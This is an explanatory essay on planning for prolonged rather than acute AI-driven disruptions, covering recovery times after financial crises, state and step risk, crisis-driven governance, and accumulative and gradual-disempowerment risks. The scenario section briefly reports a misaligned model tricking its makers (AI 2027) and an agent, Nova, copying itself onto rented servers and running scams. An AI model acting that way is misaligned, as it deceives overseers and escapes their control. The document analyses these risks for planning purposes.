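# Planning for prolonged rather than acute AI-driven disruptions

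## What separates a prolonged disruption from an acute one?

Planning for AI-driven disruption means preparing for harm that AI systems cause or speed up, such as lost jobs, attacks on computer networks, or public offices that can no longer keep up with their work. Acute and prolonged disruptions need different preparations. A disruption is acute if its main harm falls within days to months and it has a recognisable end, and prolonged if the harm continues or recurs for years, often with no clear end.

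A banking panic can end within weeks, but the income people lose afterwards takes years to recover. In October 1907, depositors rushed to withdraw their money from New York's trust companies, which were lightly regulated competitors of the banks. The worst of the runs had passed within a few weeks, but US income per person fell by 12.5% in a year and took nine years to regain its peak. *Recovery from Financial Crises* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2014) reports these figures and the equivalent ones for 99 other banking crises, which took about eight years on average to recover from.

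The runs on trust companies in the Panic of 1907 were acute, but the harm to incomes was prolonged, so the same disruption can be both.

### Onset, harm and recovery

Three lengths of time are easy to confuse. Onset is the time from the first harm to the worst point. The period of harm is the whole time during which harm continues or recurs. Recovery time runs from the start of the disruption until a stated measure returns to its earlier level, so it includes the onset.

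A disruption's onset, period of harm and recovery can differ in length. In a small accident, such as an hour-long power cut, there is no need to distinguish them. In larger disruptions, recovery can take longer than the harm or finish before it. Suppose an epidemic peaks after six months and kills people for two years before dying out. The onset is six months and the period of harm is two years, but the population may need ten years to regain its former size. Or suppose a town loses its main factory. New firms might bring the number of jobs back to its old level in four years, while the former factory workers earn less for the rest of their careers.

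Whether a disruption is acute or prolonged depends on how long the harm lasts, not how quickly it begins. The speed of onset is also a poor guide to recovery time. In the American crisis of 1893, income per person took two years to reach bottom, fell 14.2%, and took six years to return to its old peak. In the crisis of 1907, it reached bottom in one year and fell slightly less, but took nine years to recover. Britain and Italy both had banking crises in 1866, and in both countries income hit bottom after one year. Britain had recovered by the second year, while Italy took fourteen years. Some of that gap must come from depth, since Italy lost nearly 9% of its income per person and Britain less than 2%, but depth can't explain why recovery took longer after 1907 than after 1893. Four crises are too few to support a rule, but they show that a fast onset can precede either a short recovery or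 a very long one.

Recoveries can also reverse. Reinhart and Rogoff use the term "double dip" for a new fall in income before it has regained its old peak. The crises of 1893 and 1907 both had one, so the first good year did not mark the end of either.

AI capabilities have been improving quickly, but that alone does not imply that a disruption will be either brief or long. Rapid progress affects how soon harm might start and how soon it might reach its worst. How long the harm lasts depends on other speeds, such as how fast people can retrain or how fast firms can replace insecure software, and AI might or might not raise those speeds. If progress continues, a second shock could also land before people have recovered from the first, which would look a lot like a double dip.

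### When is it over?

How long a recovery takes depends on which measure has to recover. Reinhart and Rogoff chose income per person over the size of the whole economy, because in a growing population total output can pass its old peak while the average person is still poorer than before. The choice matters more when the population is growing faster, and the American population was growing by as much as 3.8% a year in the 1850s but by less than 1% when they were writing.

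The answers can vary widely. Suppose an economy's output drops by 10% overnight and then grows by 3% a year, while its population grows by 1% a year.

- Total output is back at its old level after about 3.6 years.
- Output per person is back after about 5.4 years.
- If the economy was already growing by 3% a year before the drop, it never gets back to its old path. It stays 10% below where it would have been, for good.

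All of these are reasonable readings of "recovered". The economists Antonio Fatás and Ilian Mihov have argued for the last one over the old-peak measure. Reinhart and Rogoff accept that several American recessions after the Second World War, especially those of the early 1980s, look worse when compared with an estimate of what the economy could have produced than with the previous peak.

How long a disruption lasts also depends on the rules used to date it. The National Bureau of Economic Research, whose dates for American recessions are the standard ones, treats 1937 as the peak of a new business cycle and the slump of 1938 as its trough, so by its dating the 1930s had two separate downturns. Reinhart and Rogoff count 1938 as a double dip, because income per person in 1937 was still below its 1929 level, and so they get one crisis that lasted ten years. They agree on the underlying figures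 but disagree about where one disruption stops and the next begins, and the same disagreement is likely to come up with any disruption that arrives in waves.

Whether a disruption is over also depends on whose recovery counts. If ten households each earn 100 and a shock leaves nine earning 107 and one earning 40, the average rises to 100.3. The group has recovered by that measure, but one household has lost 60% of its income. A national average can hide such losses on a much larger scale.

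### Estimating a length from past cases

To estimate how long a new disruption will last, people usually start with past ones. The past cases they choose are called the reference class. A base rate is how often something happened in those cases, or how long it lasted.

Imagine a reference class of ten disruptions. Nine of them ended, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10 years. The tenth has gone on for 15 years and isn't over. Half of the ten ended within three years, so the base rate for "over within three years" is 50%. A survival curve carries more information. It gives the share of the cases still unresolved after each number of years:

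| Years since the start | Cases still unresolved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 8 | 80% |
| 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 30% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% |

The curve is most useful once a disruption is under way. The median case in this set lasted three and a half years. A new disruption that has gone on for three years has already lasted longer than the five shortest cases, so only the other five are still relevant, and the median of those had four more years to run. At the five-year mark, the median remaining case had five more years to run. Judging by this set, the longer a disruption has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

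That need not hold elsewhere. If an ongoing disruption had the same chance of ending each year, its typical remaining time would stay the same however long it had lasted. If it became more likely to end the longer it lasted, its typical remaining time would shrink. A planner who expects a disruption in its fifth year to be nearly over is assuming this last pattern, and should check it against the curve.

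The tenth case has not ended, so its length is unknown. The other nine average 3.9 years, and counting the tenth at 15 years, the least it can be, raises the average to at least 5. Leaving out unfinished cases makes disruptions look shorter than they are, because the unfinished ones tend to be long. Reinhart and Rogoff faced this problem with the crises that began in 2007 and 2008, several of which were still running when they wrote. Where official forecasts through 2018 showed no recovery, they set the recovery date at 2019, a choice they called arbitrary. Greece therefore has a recovery time of twelve years in their data, which turned out to be too short, because Greek income per person was still far below its old peak in 2019.

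The choice of reference class can matter more than the arithmetic. Suppose five of the ten imaginary cases happened in rich countries and lasted 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 years. Then the base rate for "over within three years" is 80% among rich countries and 20% among the rest. A forecaster asked about a rich country could reasonably use the 80%, or could decide that five cases are too few to trust and use the 50% from all ten. The choice is harder with AI because it isn't obvious which past disruptions belong in the class.

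### Risk that grows with time

Length also matters because some conditions are dangerous for as long as they last. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of risk, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) takes up the distinction. State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, while transition risk, which Bostrom called step risk, comes from passing through a change once, however long the change takes. The standard example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029 (EA Forum, *State vs. step risk*), because the extra year adds risk.

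*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives an example that includes both prolonged and acute risk. A patient with severe heart disease faces a small risk of death every day, and that risk accumulates over time. Bypass surgery carries a much larger risk, but the patient faces it only once.

State risk has a simple formula. Let r be the chance of disaster in any one year and t the number of years. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through all t of them is (1 − r)^t, provided that r stays the same and one year's luck has no effect on the next. The chance that disaster strikes at some point is therefore

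1 − (1 − r)^t.

If a condition carries a 1% risk of an event each year, the chance that the event happens within ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. This is slightly less than 10% because each year's risk applies only if the event hasn't already happened. The chance rises to about 39% over fifty years and 63% over a hundred, so an event whose risk looks negligible in an annual budget becomes more likely than not if the condition lasts a lifetime.

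Real rates change, so the chances of getting through each year have to be multiplied one at a time. Halving the 1% annual rate at the start brings the ten-year risk down to 4.9%, while halving it after five years brings it down to only 7.3%. For this reason, Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017) recommends reducing ongoing state risks as early as possible, which is one of its few firm recommendations. Sandberg had tried to draw up a survival curve for humanity, like the tables insurers use for individuals, and concluded that nobody knows enough to fill in the numbers.

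The rate can also rise. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described climate change as a risk factor, meaning something that makes other dangers worse. A century of constant pressure and international squabbling would leave the world less prepared for them. Ord thought mass unemployment caused by AI could be another risk factor. In the formula, a long strain of this sort would raise r for several unrelated dangers at once. If a 1% annual rate doubles after five years, the ten-year risk rises from 9.6% to 14%.

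*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a version in which the rate, called the hazard rate, can change from moment to moment. The chance of surviving is e^(−X), where X is the area under the graph of the hazard rate over time. At a steady 1% a year for ten years, X is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 9.5%, almost the same as before. This version is most useful when there is no end date. If the hazard rate stays above some fixed positive level forever, the area grows without limit and disaster is eventually certain. Long-run survival is possible only if the rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep the area finite.

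The same paper illustrates why the two kinds of risk need separate treatment. If the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, and all technology speeds up together, society spends less time at each dangerous stage, so its total risk falls or stays the same. If instead each dangerous technology is a single experiment that may go wrong, running the same experiments sooner leaves the odds unchanged.

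Decisions often involve both the risk of making a change and the risk of waiting. Suppose a change carries a 10% chance of disaster today, and five years of preparation would cut this to 5%, but waiting exposes the world to a state risk of 1% a year. Going ahead now gives a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Waiting gives 0.99⁵ × 0.95, or about 90.3%. The options are nearly equal, and a slightly higher state risk would make going ahead now the better choice.

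The distinction between state and step risks doesn't line up neatly with the one between acute and prolonged disruptions. A two-week military standoff carries a state risk on each of its days, while a transition, which carries a step risk, can take thirty years. The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group note on Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low by comparison. Classifying AI this way leaves open how long the step takes, and whether a catastrophe would come abruptly or build up from smaller harms, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls decisive and accumulative risk. If the transition to advanced AI took twenty years and each year brought its own 1% chance of disaster, the total risk would be about 18%, and it would depend on the length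 of the transition just as a state risk does.

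## Does thinking about AI risk favour sudden events over long ones?

If people who plan for AI risk picture one terrible event, they will prepare badly for disruptions that last for years. The evidence that they do this is mixed. Their plans often target a single event or take effect only after one, but many of their scenarios begin slowly and have no clear end.

### The acute risk period

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose leaders think that rushing to build smarter-than-human AI will very likely cause human extinction. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) took some hope from the possibility that humanity might start a megaproject "squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period". The usual definition of this period doesn't specify a length, although "acute" suggests something brief. *Acute Risk Period*, a wiki entry on the AI risk forum LessWrong, describes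 it as the period of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation. Nuclear war could do this, and so could an AI that quickly became more powerful than the rest of humanity combined. The period ends once people have spread across the stars and no single act could kill them all, which could take a very long time.

So the feared event is sudden, but the danger of it may last for generations. That makes the acute risk period a state risk.

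MIRI also expects its remedy to be slow. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a worldwide halt to the development of AI far smarter than humans, which they expect might have to last for decades. MIRI does fear one sudden event, but it doesn't expect preventing it to be quick, so its vocabulary is weaker evidence of a focus on sudden events than it looks.

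### Waiting for a crisis

Some people also expect a sudden event to make AI governance rules possible. MIRI thought that policy groundwork laid in 2023 could prove useful after a major AI disaster short of extinction. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, bases its whole strategy on this idea.

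Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible in normal times, because the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, companies know far more about their systems than regulators do, and governments disagree about basic facts. A crisis can change this because it shortens the time for decisions, weakens the people who would usually block them and makes the harm of doing nothing obvious. They use the term "focusing event" for a rare and highly visible shock that concentrates harm and holds attention. Attention soon moves on, so they want governments to have draft treaties ready. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration. American officials had a full draft years before other governments were willing to agree.

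The paper examines three past crises:

- After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments set up the Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III rules for bank capital.
- In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost the British health service £92 million, but a security researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, while international rules barely changed.
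- COVID-19 killed more than seven million people on official figures, and perhaps 19 to 36 million if excess deaths count. It left little lasting international machinery.

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what existed beforehand. Banking already had central banks, finance ministries and an international forum that could act, and all the major economies were suffering at once. In the pandemic, governments disputed where the virus came from, politicians fought over the experts, and the World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that a crisis may produce no useful rules.

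Three cases can't show that sudden harm leads to rules and slow harm doesn't, especially when all three began with a shock. The crisis that produced the most new rules also did economic damage that lasted for years, and the briefest one changed little outside Britain. Climate change is the paper's example of slow harm, and governments' commitments on it fall well short of the problem. Slow job losses from AI would probably do badly on the paper's conditions too. They would reach different countries at different times, and economists would argue over whether AI or an ordinary recession was to blame. A strategy that depends on a crisis is therefore least useful when harm builds up slowly.

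In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht argues generally against relying on shocks, with jobs as one of the main examples. Suppose consulting and software firms hire slightly fewer people each year, online gig work declines, and each new company creates fewer jobs than earlier ones did. No single month looks bad enough to make headlines. By the time enough people have lost out to matter politically, the harm that policy should have prevented has already happened. Leicht thinks there may be no wake-up call on this issue "until it's far too late".

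Leicht also doubts that a real shock would help much. A cyberattack planned with AI would look like the work of a skilled gang, and investigators might establish AI's role only after public attention had moved on. The first scandal might also concern something minor, such as a deepfake, and lawmakers would settle into positions that didn't fit the larger dangers. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the border fortifications that France completed in the 1930s. The French took the German threat seriously but prepared for the previous war, and in 1940 the German army went round the line.

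Slow harm can still reach politicians through elections. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that if AI causes economic pain for most voters, a democratic government will have to respond, although it will respond better if it has thought about the problem in advance. Leicht and Barak could both be right. Voters may force a response to a long disruption, but only after several years, and only if the losses fall on most of them. A disruption that mainly hits young people looking for their first job might never force a response.

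### Early arrival and long duration

Toby Ord worries about a different kind of narrowness, a focus on early dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, so plans should cover a wide range of dates. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred, and roughly a one-in-five chance within five years. Ord supports extra effort on the early dates as a hedge, because the world is least prepared for them, but thinks people who work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on early arrival. Ord isn't sure, since it is hard to know what everyone is working on, but sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines.

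Ord writes about when AI will arrive, which doesn't determine how long the disruption will last. Whether AI arrives next year or in 2060, it could take over in a week or cause thirty years of unemployment. One of Ord's examples of a transformative effect is that AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable, in which case the arrival date would mark the start of a disruption with no end.

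Betting that transformative AI will arrive early would still harm preparation for a long disruption. Ord lists work that pays off only after some years, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or rising through a government department. Much of the preparation an institution needs for a decade of strain is work of this kind. Later arrival also leaves more time for disruption beforehand. Ord imagines that if transformative AI came in 2035, weaker systems might already have pushed unemployment above 10%.

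### What the scenarios describe

Written scenarios are a better test than slogans because an author who describes events year by year has to decide when the trouble starts and stops. Four published works give a small sample.

AI 2027 is the best-known scenario. Barak describes it as a chain of AI models, each helping to build and align the next, until a badly misaligned model, meaning one with goals its makers never intended, tricks them and makes its successor worse. Ord describes it as the story of a lab that recklessly lets AI improve itself, and says it was meant to illustrate how things could go if AI came early. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had already moved his median date for AI's arrival later by the time of writing. But many news outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction, which explains some of its reputation for narrowness.

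*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five storylines with two endings each. Barak's essay describes several ways AI could go badly by 2030 or a little later. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is a list of arguments, so it can show only whether speed and duration matter to the case for worrying about AI.

None of these authors classified their work by speed or length. The entries below are judgements based on what they wrote, except the AI 2027 row, which follows Barak's description.

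| Work | How the trouble starts | How long it lasts | Does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Step by step, over several generations of models | Not given | No, it leads towards a permanent loss of control |
| Centre for Future Generations, ten endings | Within 24 hours in one ending, over months or years in most | From about a year to forever | Over or easing in three, unfinished in six, permanent in one |
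| Windows on Theory, "hot mess" | Piece by piece, from several causes | Not given | Unfinished |
| AI Impacts, ten arguments | One argument concerns speed, nine don't | Not given | Not given, but an existential catastrophe is permanent |

The ten European endings carry most of the information. Three turn out fairly well. In one, AI shares crash and investors recover their nerve the following year. In another, governments agree on a licensing treaty, and in a third AI produces abundance. Six stories stop while the trouble is still going on:

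- Hackers using freely available AI leave everyone in a state of constant vigilance.
- AI agents make many office workers' skills less useful.
- American AI firms suspend their services in Europe.
- An agreement between the US and China to hold back new models starts to give way.
- War breaks out over Taiwan.
- A standoff between the great powers flares up again and again.

The office-worker ending is mild, and another reader might count it as a success. In the last ending, AI-controlled drones kill dozens of leaders within 24 hours, and the story then jumps to 2196, when the human population is down to 220 million. Apart from that epilogue, no story goes beyond 2032.

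The scenario writers don't seem to favour sudden events. Their scenarios cover too little time to show how long a slow disruption lasts, and a reader could easily conclude that the following ten years don't matter. Reinhart and Rogoff had the same problem with banking crises that hadn't ended when they wrote.

One storyline does show a brief event with lasting effects. An AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000 from scams before its developer and US Cyber Command shut it down. Governments hold a summit within months, much as Wilkinson and colleagues would hope. In the better of the two endings, the licensing treaty comes more than three years after the breach, when public trust is only starting to recover. In the other, the treaty never comes and trust is still fragile in 2031.

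Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of smaller failures rather than a single event. In one scenario Barak sketches, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their richest clients. Terrorists then use AI in a moderate-sized attack, and a panicked US government restricts new models to laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. Barak compares this to the First World War, which had one immediate trigger and many underlying causes, and which none of the parties meant to become a four-year war.

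Barak finds the AI 2027 scenario much more realistic than the story of an AI called Sable in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly because AI 2027 depends less on a sudden jump in ability. Other writers focus more on gradual harm. Kasirzadeh writes about accumulative risk, some researchers study a slow loss of human influence, and others expect AI to spread over decades, as earlier technologies did.

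### A short period that may last centuries

Writers on existential risk have also long discussed a prolonged period of danger. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is unusually high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. EA Forum's *Time of perils* explains why the researcher Carl Shulman expects the period to last only a few centuries. In his view, cheap detection and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, local production would let economies regrow after a shock, and AI that shares human goals would block AI that doesn't.

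The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, showed how much depends on the length of this period. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. If neither ever changes, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r,

which comes to 4v when r is 20%. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v. Reducing the risk from 20% to 18% is a cut of one tenth, so it is worth a tenth of one century. Many people believe that reducing extinction risk is worth astronomically more than this.

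To get a much larger number, Thorstad argues, they need the danger to end soon. Suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The second part is the extra chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by the value of that period. It shrinks quickly as N grows. The table uses r = 20%, s = 1% and f = 0.1.

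| Length of the dangerous period | Value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% |
|---|---|
| One century | 2.0v |
| Ten centuries | 0.36v |
| Fifty centuries | 0.10v |
| No end | 0.10v |

Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's later paper, *High risk, low reward*, defines a short period as "less than 50 centuries". With these numbers, a period of fifty centuries is as bad as one that never ends, because humanity has almost no chance of surviving it.

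Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false and answers three arguments for it. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad doubts that better coordination or more patience would bring the risk below 1% a century. The second comes from a model by Aschenbrenner, in which societies accept more risk while poor and spend more on safety once rich. Thorstad considers this the best of the three, but objects that the model's risk comes from consumption, while the worst real dangers seem to come from technology, and that nobody knows whether more safety work would be enough to contain them. The third is that settling other planets would protect humanity, but Thorstad replies that it would do little against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

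This debate spans centuries, which counts against the charge that people who study existential risk think only in days and months. But the long-lasting danger it considers is that of a sudden end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner sum up the common claim as a period in which civilisation "will secure stability or perish", which leaves out a civilisation that survives in poor condition. Thorstad's formulas have the same gap. Each century has its full value unless extinction comes first, and some versions let that value rise over time. The formulas don't represent a temporary fall in value, such as thirty years of mass unemployment or failing public services would cause.

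### Neglect or priority?

The best argument for concentrating on sudden catastrophes is that some losses are permanent. Scher and colleagues list several dangers from advanced AI, including economic collapse, war, new biological weapons and police states, and think humanity can probably survive all of them. Permanently losing control to an AI, or going extinct, would be worse because nobody could undo it. A government that handles job losses badly, by contrast, can change its policy.

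In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, as Thorstad recounts in *High risk, low reward*. Parfit judged the second war many times worse, even though recovery from the first would take centuries, because the second would also end every future life. By that standard, almost any long disruption is minor compared with extinction.

The strength of this priority depends on how long the danger lasts. If a prolonged disruption in Thorstad's model lowers the value of this century by a tenth without affecting the risk of extinction, the expected loss is 0.08v, because there is a 20% chance that the century's value is lost anyway. If the dangerous period ends within a century, cutting extinction risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 25 times as much as avoiding that disruption. If the danger never ends, the cut is worth only slightly more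 than avoiding the disruption. The inputs are invented, and the model doesn't include what either improvement would cost. But someone who thinks the case for preventing extinction is overwhelming has to believe that the danger will be over fairly soon.

Even a 25-fold difference would justify giving the first money and the best people to preventing extinction, but not neglecting long disruptions. To leave long disruptions out of a plan, a planner would also need to believe that further spending on them achieves nothing, or that it always takes something away from preventing extinction. The second belief is plausible if an AI takeover is a year or two away, since slow work would have no time to produce results. It is harder to defend on Ord's estimate, which gives about a four-in-five chance that transformative AI will take more than five years to arrive. Even MIRI researchers, polled in late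 2023, gave a median of nine years until AI matches humans, which is long enough for a serious prolonged disruption to come first.

The defence also conflates "sudden" with "irreversible". WannaCry was sudden, but people repaired the damage. A slow loss of control would be permanent if people handed over one decision after another until they couldn't take any of them back. One of the AI Impacts arguments describes almost exactly this, with AI systems becoming better than humans at making decisions, people letting them make most decisions, and humans losing control of the future. Permanence is a good reason to prioritise such outcomes, even if they arrive slowly.

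A disruption that humanity can survive might make one it can't survive more likely. Barak's sketch, for example, begins with job losses and ends with two powers close to war. So even a planner who cares only about extinction has a reason to shorten prolonged disruptions. How often they raise that risk is an open question. Barak's sketch is one possible story, and Barak gives it no probability.

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would need long-lasting institutions too. It would ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and officials would have to approve and monitor those above 10^22. Officials might have to revise these limits repeatedly, because better algorithms make it possible to train more capable models with the same amount of computing. Inspectors would track specialised AI chips and would at first have continuing physical access to them. The United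 States and China would have to keep trusting these checks through recessions and changes of government for as long as the halt lasted, which could be decades. Scher and colleagues say a halt would also help against mass unemployment caused by AI. But their agreement would leave currently available AI in use, so some job losses could continue during the halt.

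## How could AI cause disruption that lasts for years?

Most AI scenarios end around 2030, too early to show whether the disruption would last, so the case for prolonged disruption rests on its possible causes. Small harms could add up, people could lose influence over their own institutions, workers could lose one job after another, and organisations could face a constant stream of urgent software repairs. There is some evidence for the early steps in these accounts, but much less for the later ones.

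### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where the harm comes from the total of many emissions that each matter little.

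In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each damage one part of society, whereas a takeover would start from one source and reach almost everything at once. The accumulating damage spreads through the links between the economy, politics and the military. It can also reinforce itself, as when citizens resist closer government surveillance, the government responds with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken each time. Society may partly recover between shocks, but each shock leaves it less able to correct itself.

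Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment that takes place in 2040. Its name, MISTER, comes from the initials of six strands:

- Manipulation: personalised propaganda and fake videos make reasoned public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.
- Surveillance: democracies adopt monitoring methods that people used to associate with authoritarian states.
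- Trust: people who assume they are under observation censor themselves and lose faith in their institutions.
- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, few new ones have appeared, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
- Rights infringement: AI systems single people out for suspicion, and nobody has to explain why.

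In one possible scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order together. Failures spread to hospitals and communication networks, governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

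According to the theory, even a modest shock could bring down a weakened society. But the trigger in the example, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so readers can't tell how much the years of decay contributed.

Some of the strands have real precedents. Kasirzadeh cites a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups in Poland. The economic figures are fictional. The links between the strands are conjecture, and Kasirzadeh says researchers still need to model the feedback and check the models against historical data. Kasirzadeh does not say where the breaking point lies or how many years it would take to reach it.

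One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread fast, but it didn't cause the kind of collapse needed to support the argument.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives a more concrete reason why harms might compound. In a polycrisis, several harms interact and do more damage together than they would separately. Bales argues that this could happen because society has limited capacity to respond to problems, and any harm that reduces this capacity makes the others worse. For example, inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state, and emergencies could use up money and staff. Rich people could buy protection from the damage and so have little reason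 to act, and disinformation could prevent agreement about what has gone wrong.

The point about money and staff has the most direct evidence. During the peaks of the pandemic, the British health system had little capacity for anything else. Bales also cites research on disaster fatigue, in which repeated disasters make a society less resilient.

Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. A catastrophe could still happen in three ways, all of which Bales calls speculative. Power could become extremely concentrated, people could hand most decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests, or a weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover it would otherwise have resisted. Bales deliberately focuses on cases where AI does more harm than good, but notes that interactions could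 also help, for instance if a dramatic accident led to careful regulation. Bales therefore argues that a polycrisis is possible but gives little idea of how likely one is.

Slow harm is also hard to detect. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be reasonable, and none would look like an incident, but over many sessions the assistant could make other explanations harder to consider. Researchers would struggle to tell whether the assistant had caused the person's isolation or the isolation had led the person to the assistant. They would also have to decide what to measure and for how long. Averages could also hide the harm. In one study of adolescents, social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse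 moods for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

Li and colleagues present these as mechanisms to investigate and don't claim that repeated use of AI is harmful. If they are right about the difficulties, nobody could say when such a disruption began, so there would be no starting point for measuring its recovery time.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI can do the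 work better and more cheaply, the dependence disappears, and deliberate control becomes weaker too.

The economy is a clear example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. If AI replaces most workers, money will stop flowing mainly to people, and firms will have less reason to make what people want. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions may lose out to firms that don't. People's expectations of automation could also speed this up, because fewer will train for work they think machines will take over.

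Governments that depend less on their citizens' taxes may also listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live largely on income from resources such as oil, and suggest that taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. Automating police and armies would also remove the chance that officers refuse an order. Communities that adopted the most harmful ideas have tended to fail, which limited how far those ideas spread, but ideas that AI systems create and pass among themselves wouldn't need healthy human communities to survive.

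Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another can shift the problem from one to the other. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, it would relieve poverty, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

The severity of the disruption could vary. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, or even get richer, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford basic necessities, perhaps because firms run by AI outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to the loss of viable jobs and people can no longer pay for what they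 need to survive.

Reinhart and Rogoff measured financial crises by how long income per person took to recover. The relative version would never appear in that measure because income per person wouldn't fall. Measured by influence, though, the disruption could be permanent.

The early steps have reasonable support. Modern economies depend on human work, and rentier states are a precedent for governments that depend less on their people. The precedent is mixed, though, because Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so much may depend on how strong a country's institutions are when AI income arrives. The claims that AI will replace people in most roles and that no system of redistribution could preserve their influence are forecasts. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse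 before full automation. If that is right, several years of rising wages would be weak evidence about what comes next.

### Job losses with nowhere to go

In a less extreme scenario, AI replaces many workers but leaves most jobs alone. Kinder, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, calls the period between today's mostly intact labour market and a possible future of abundance the "messy middle", and thinks it could last years or even decades. Kinder uses the example of an airport to explain why full automation is unlikely to come soon. Airports need people to calm angry passengers, load bags, push wheelchairs and unblock toilets, and most of those jobs will probably still exist in ten years.

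AI is best placed to replace work that people do at a computer, which includes many of the best-paid jobs. Kinder describes two people who lost such jobs. One was a senior official at the American aid agency USAID who earned about $200,000 a year and may retrain as a teacher, a job that would pay about $80,000. The other was a semiconductor engineer in his early sixties who earned a similar salary and now makes $30,000 to $40,000 driving for Uber. AI didn't directly cause either loss, but Waymo's driverless taxis threaten the engineer's new job.

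Kinder argues that the usual advice to learn a trade has limits. Training takes years, and plumbers earn good money partly because there aren't many of them. If large numbers of former lawyers and consultants entered the trades, wages would fall. Moving to another office job may not work either if AI is also taking over that kind of work, a situation Kinder compares to musical chairs, with fewer chairs in each round.

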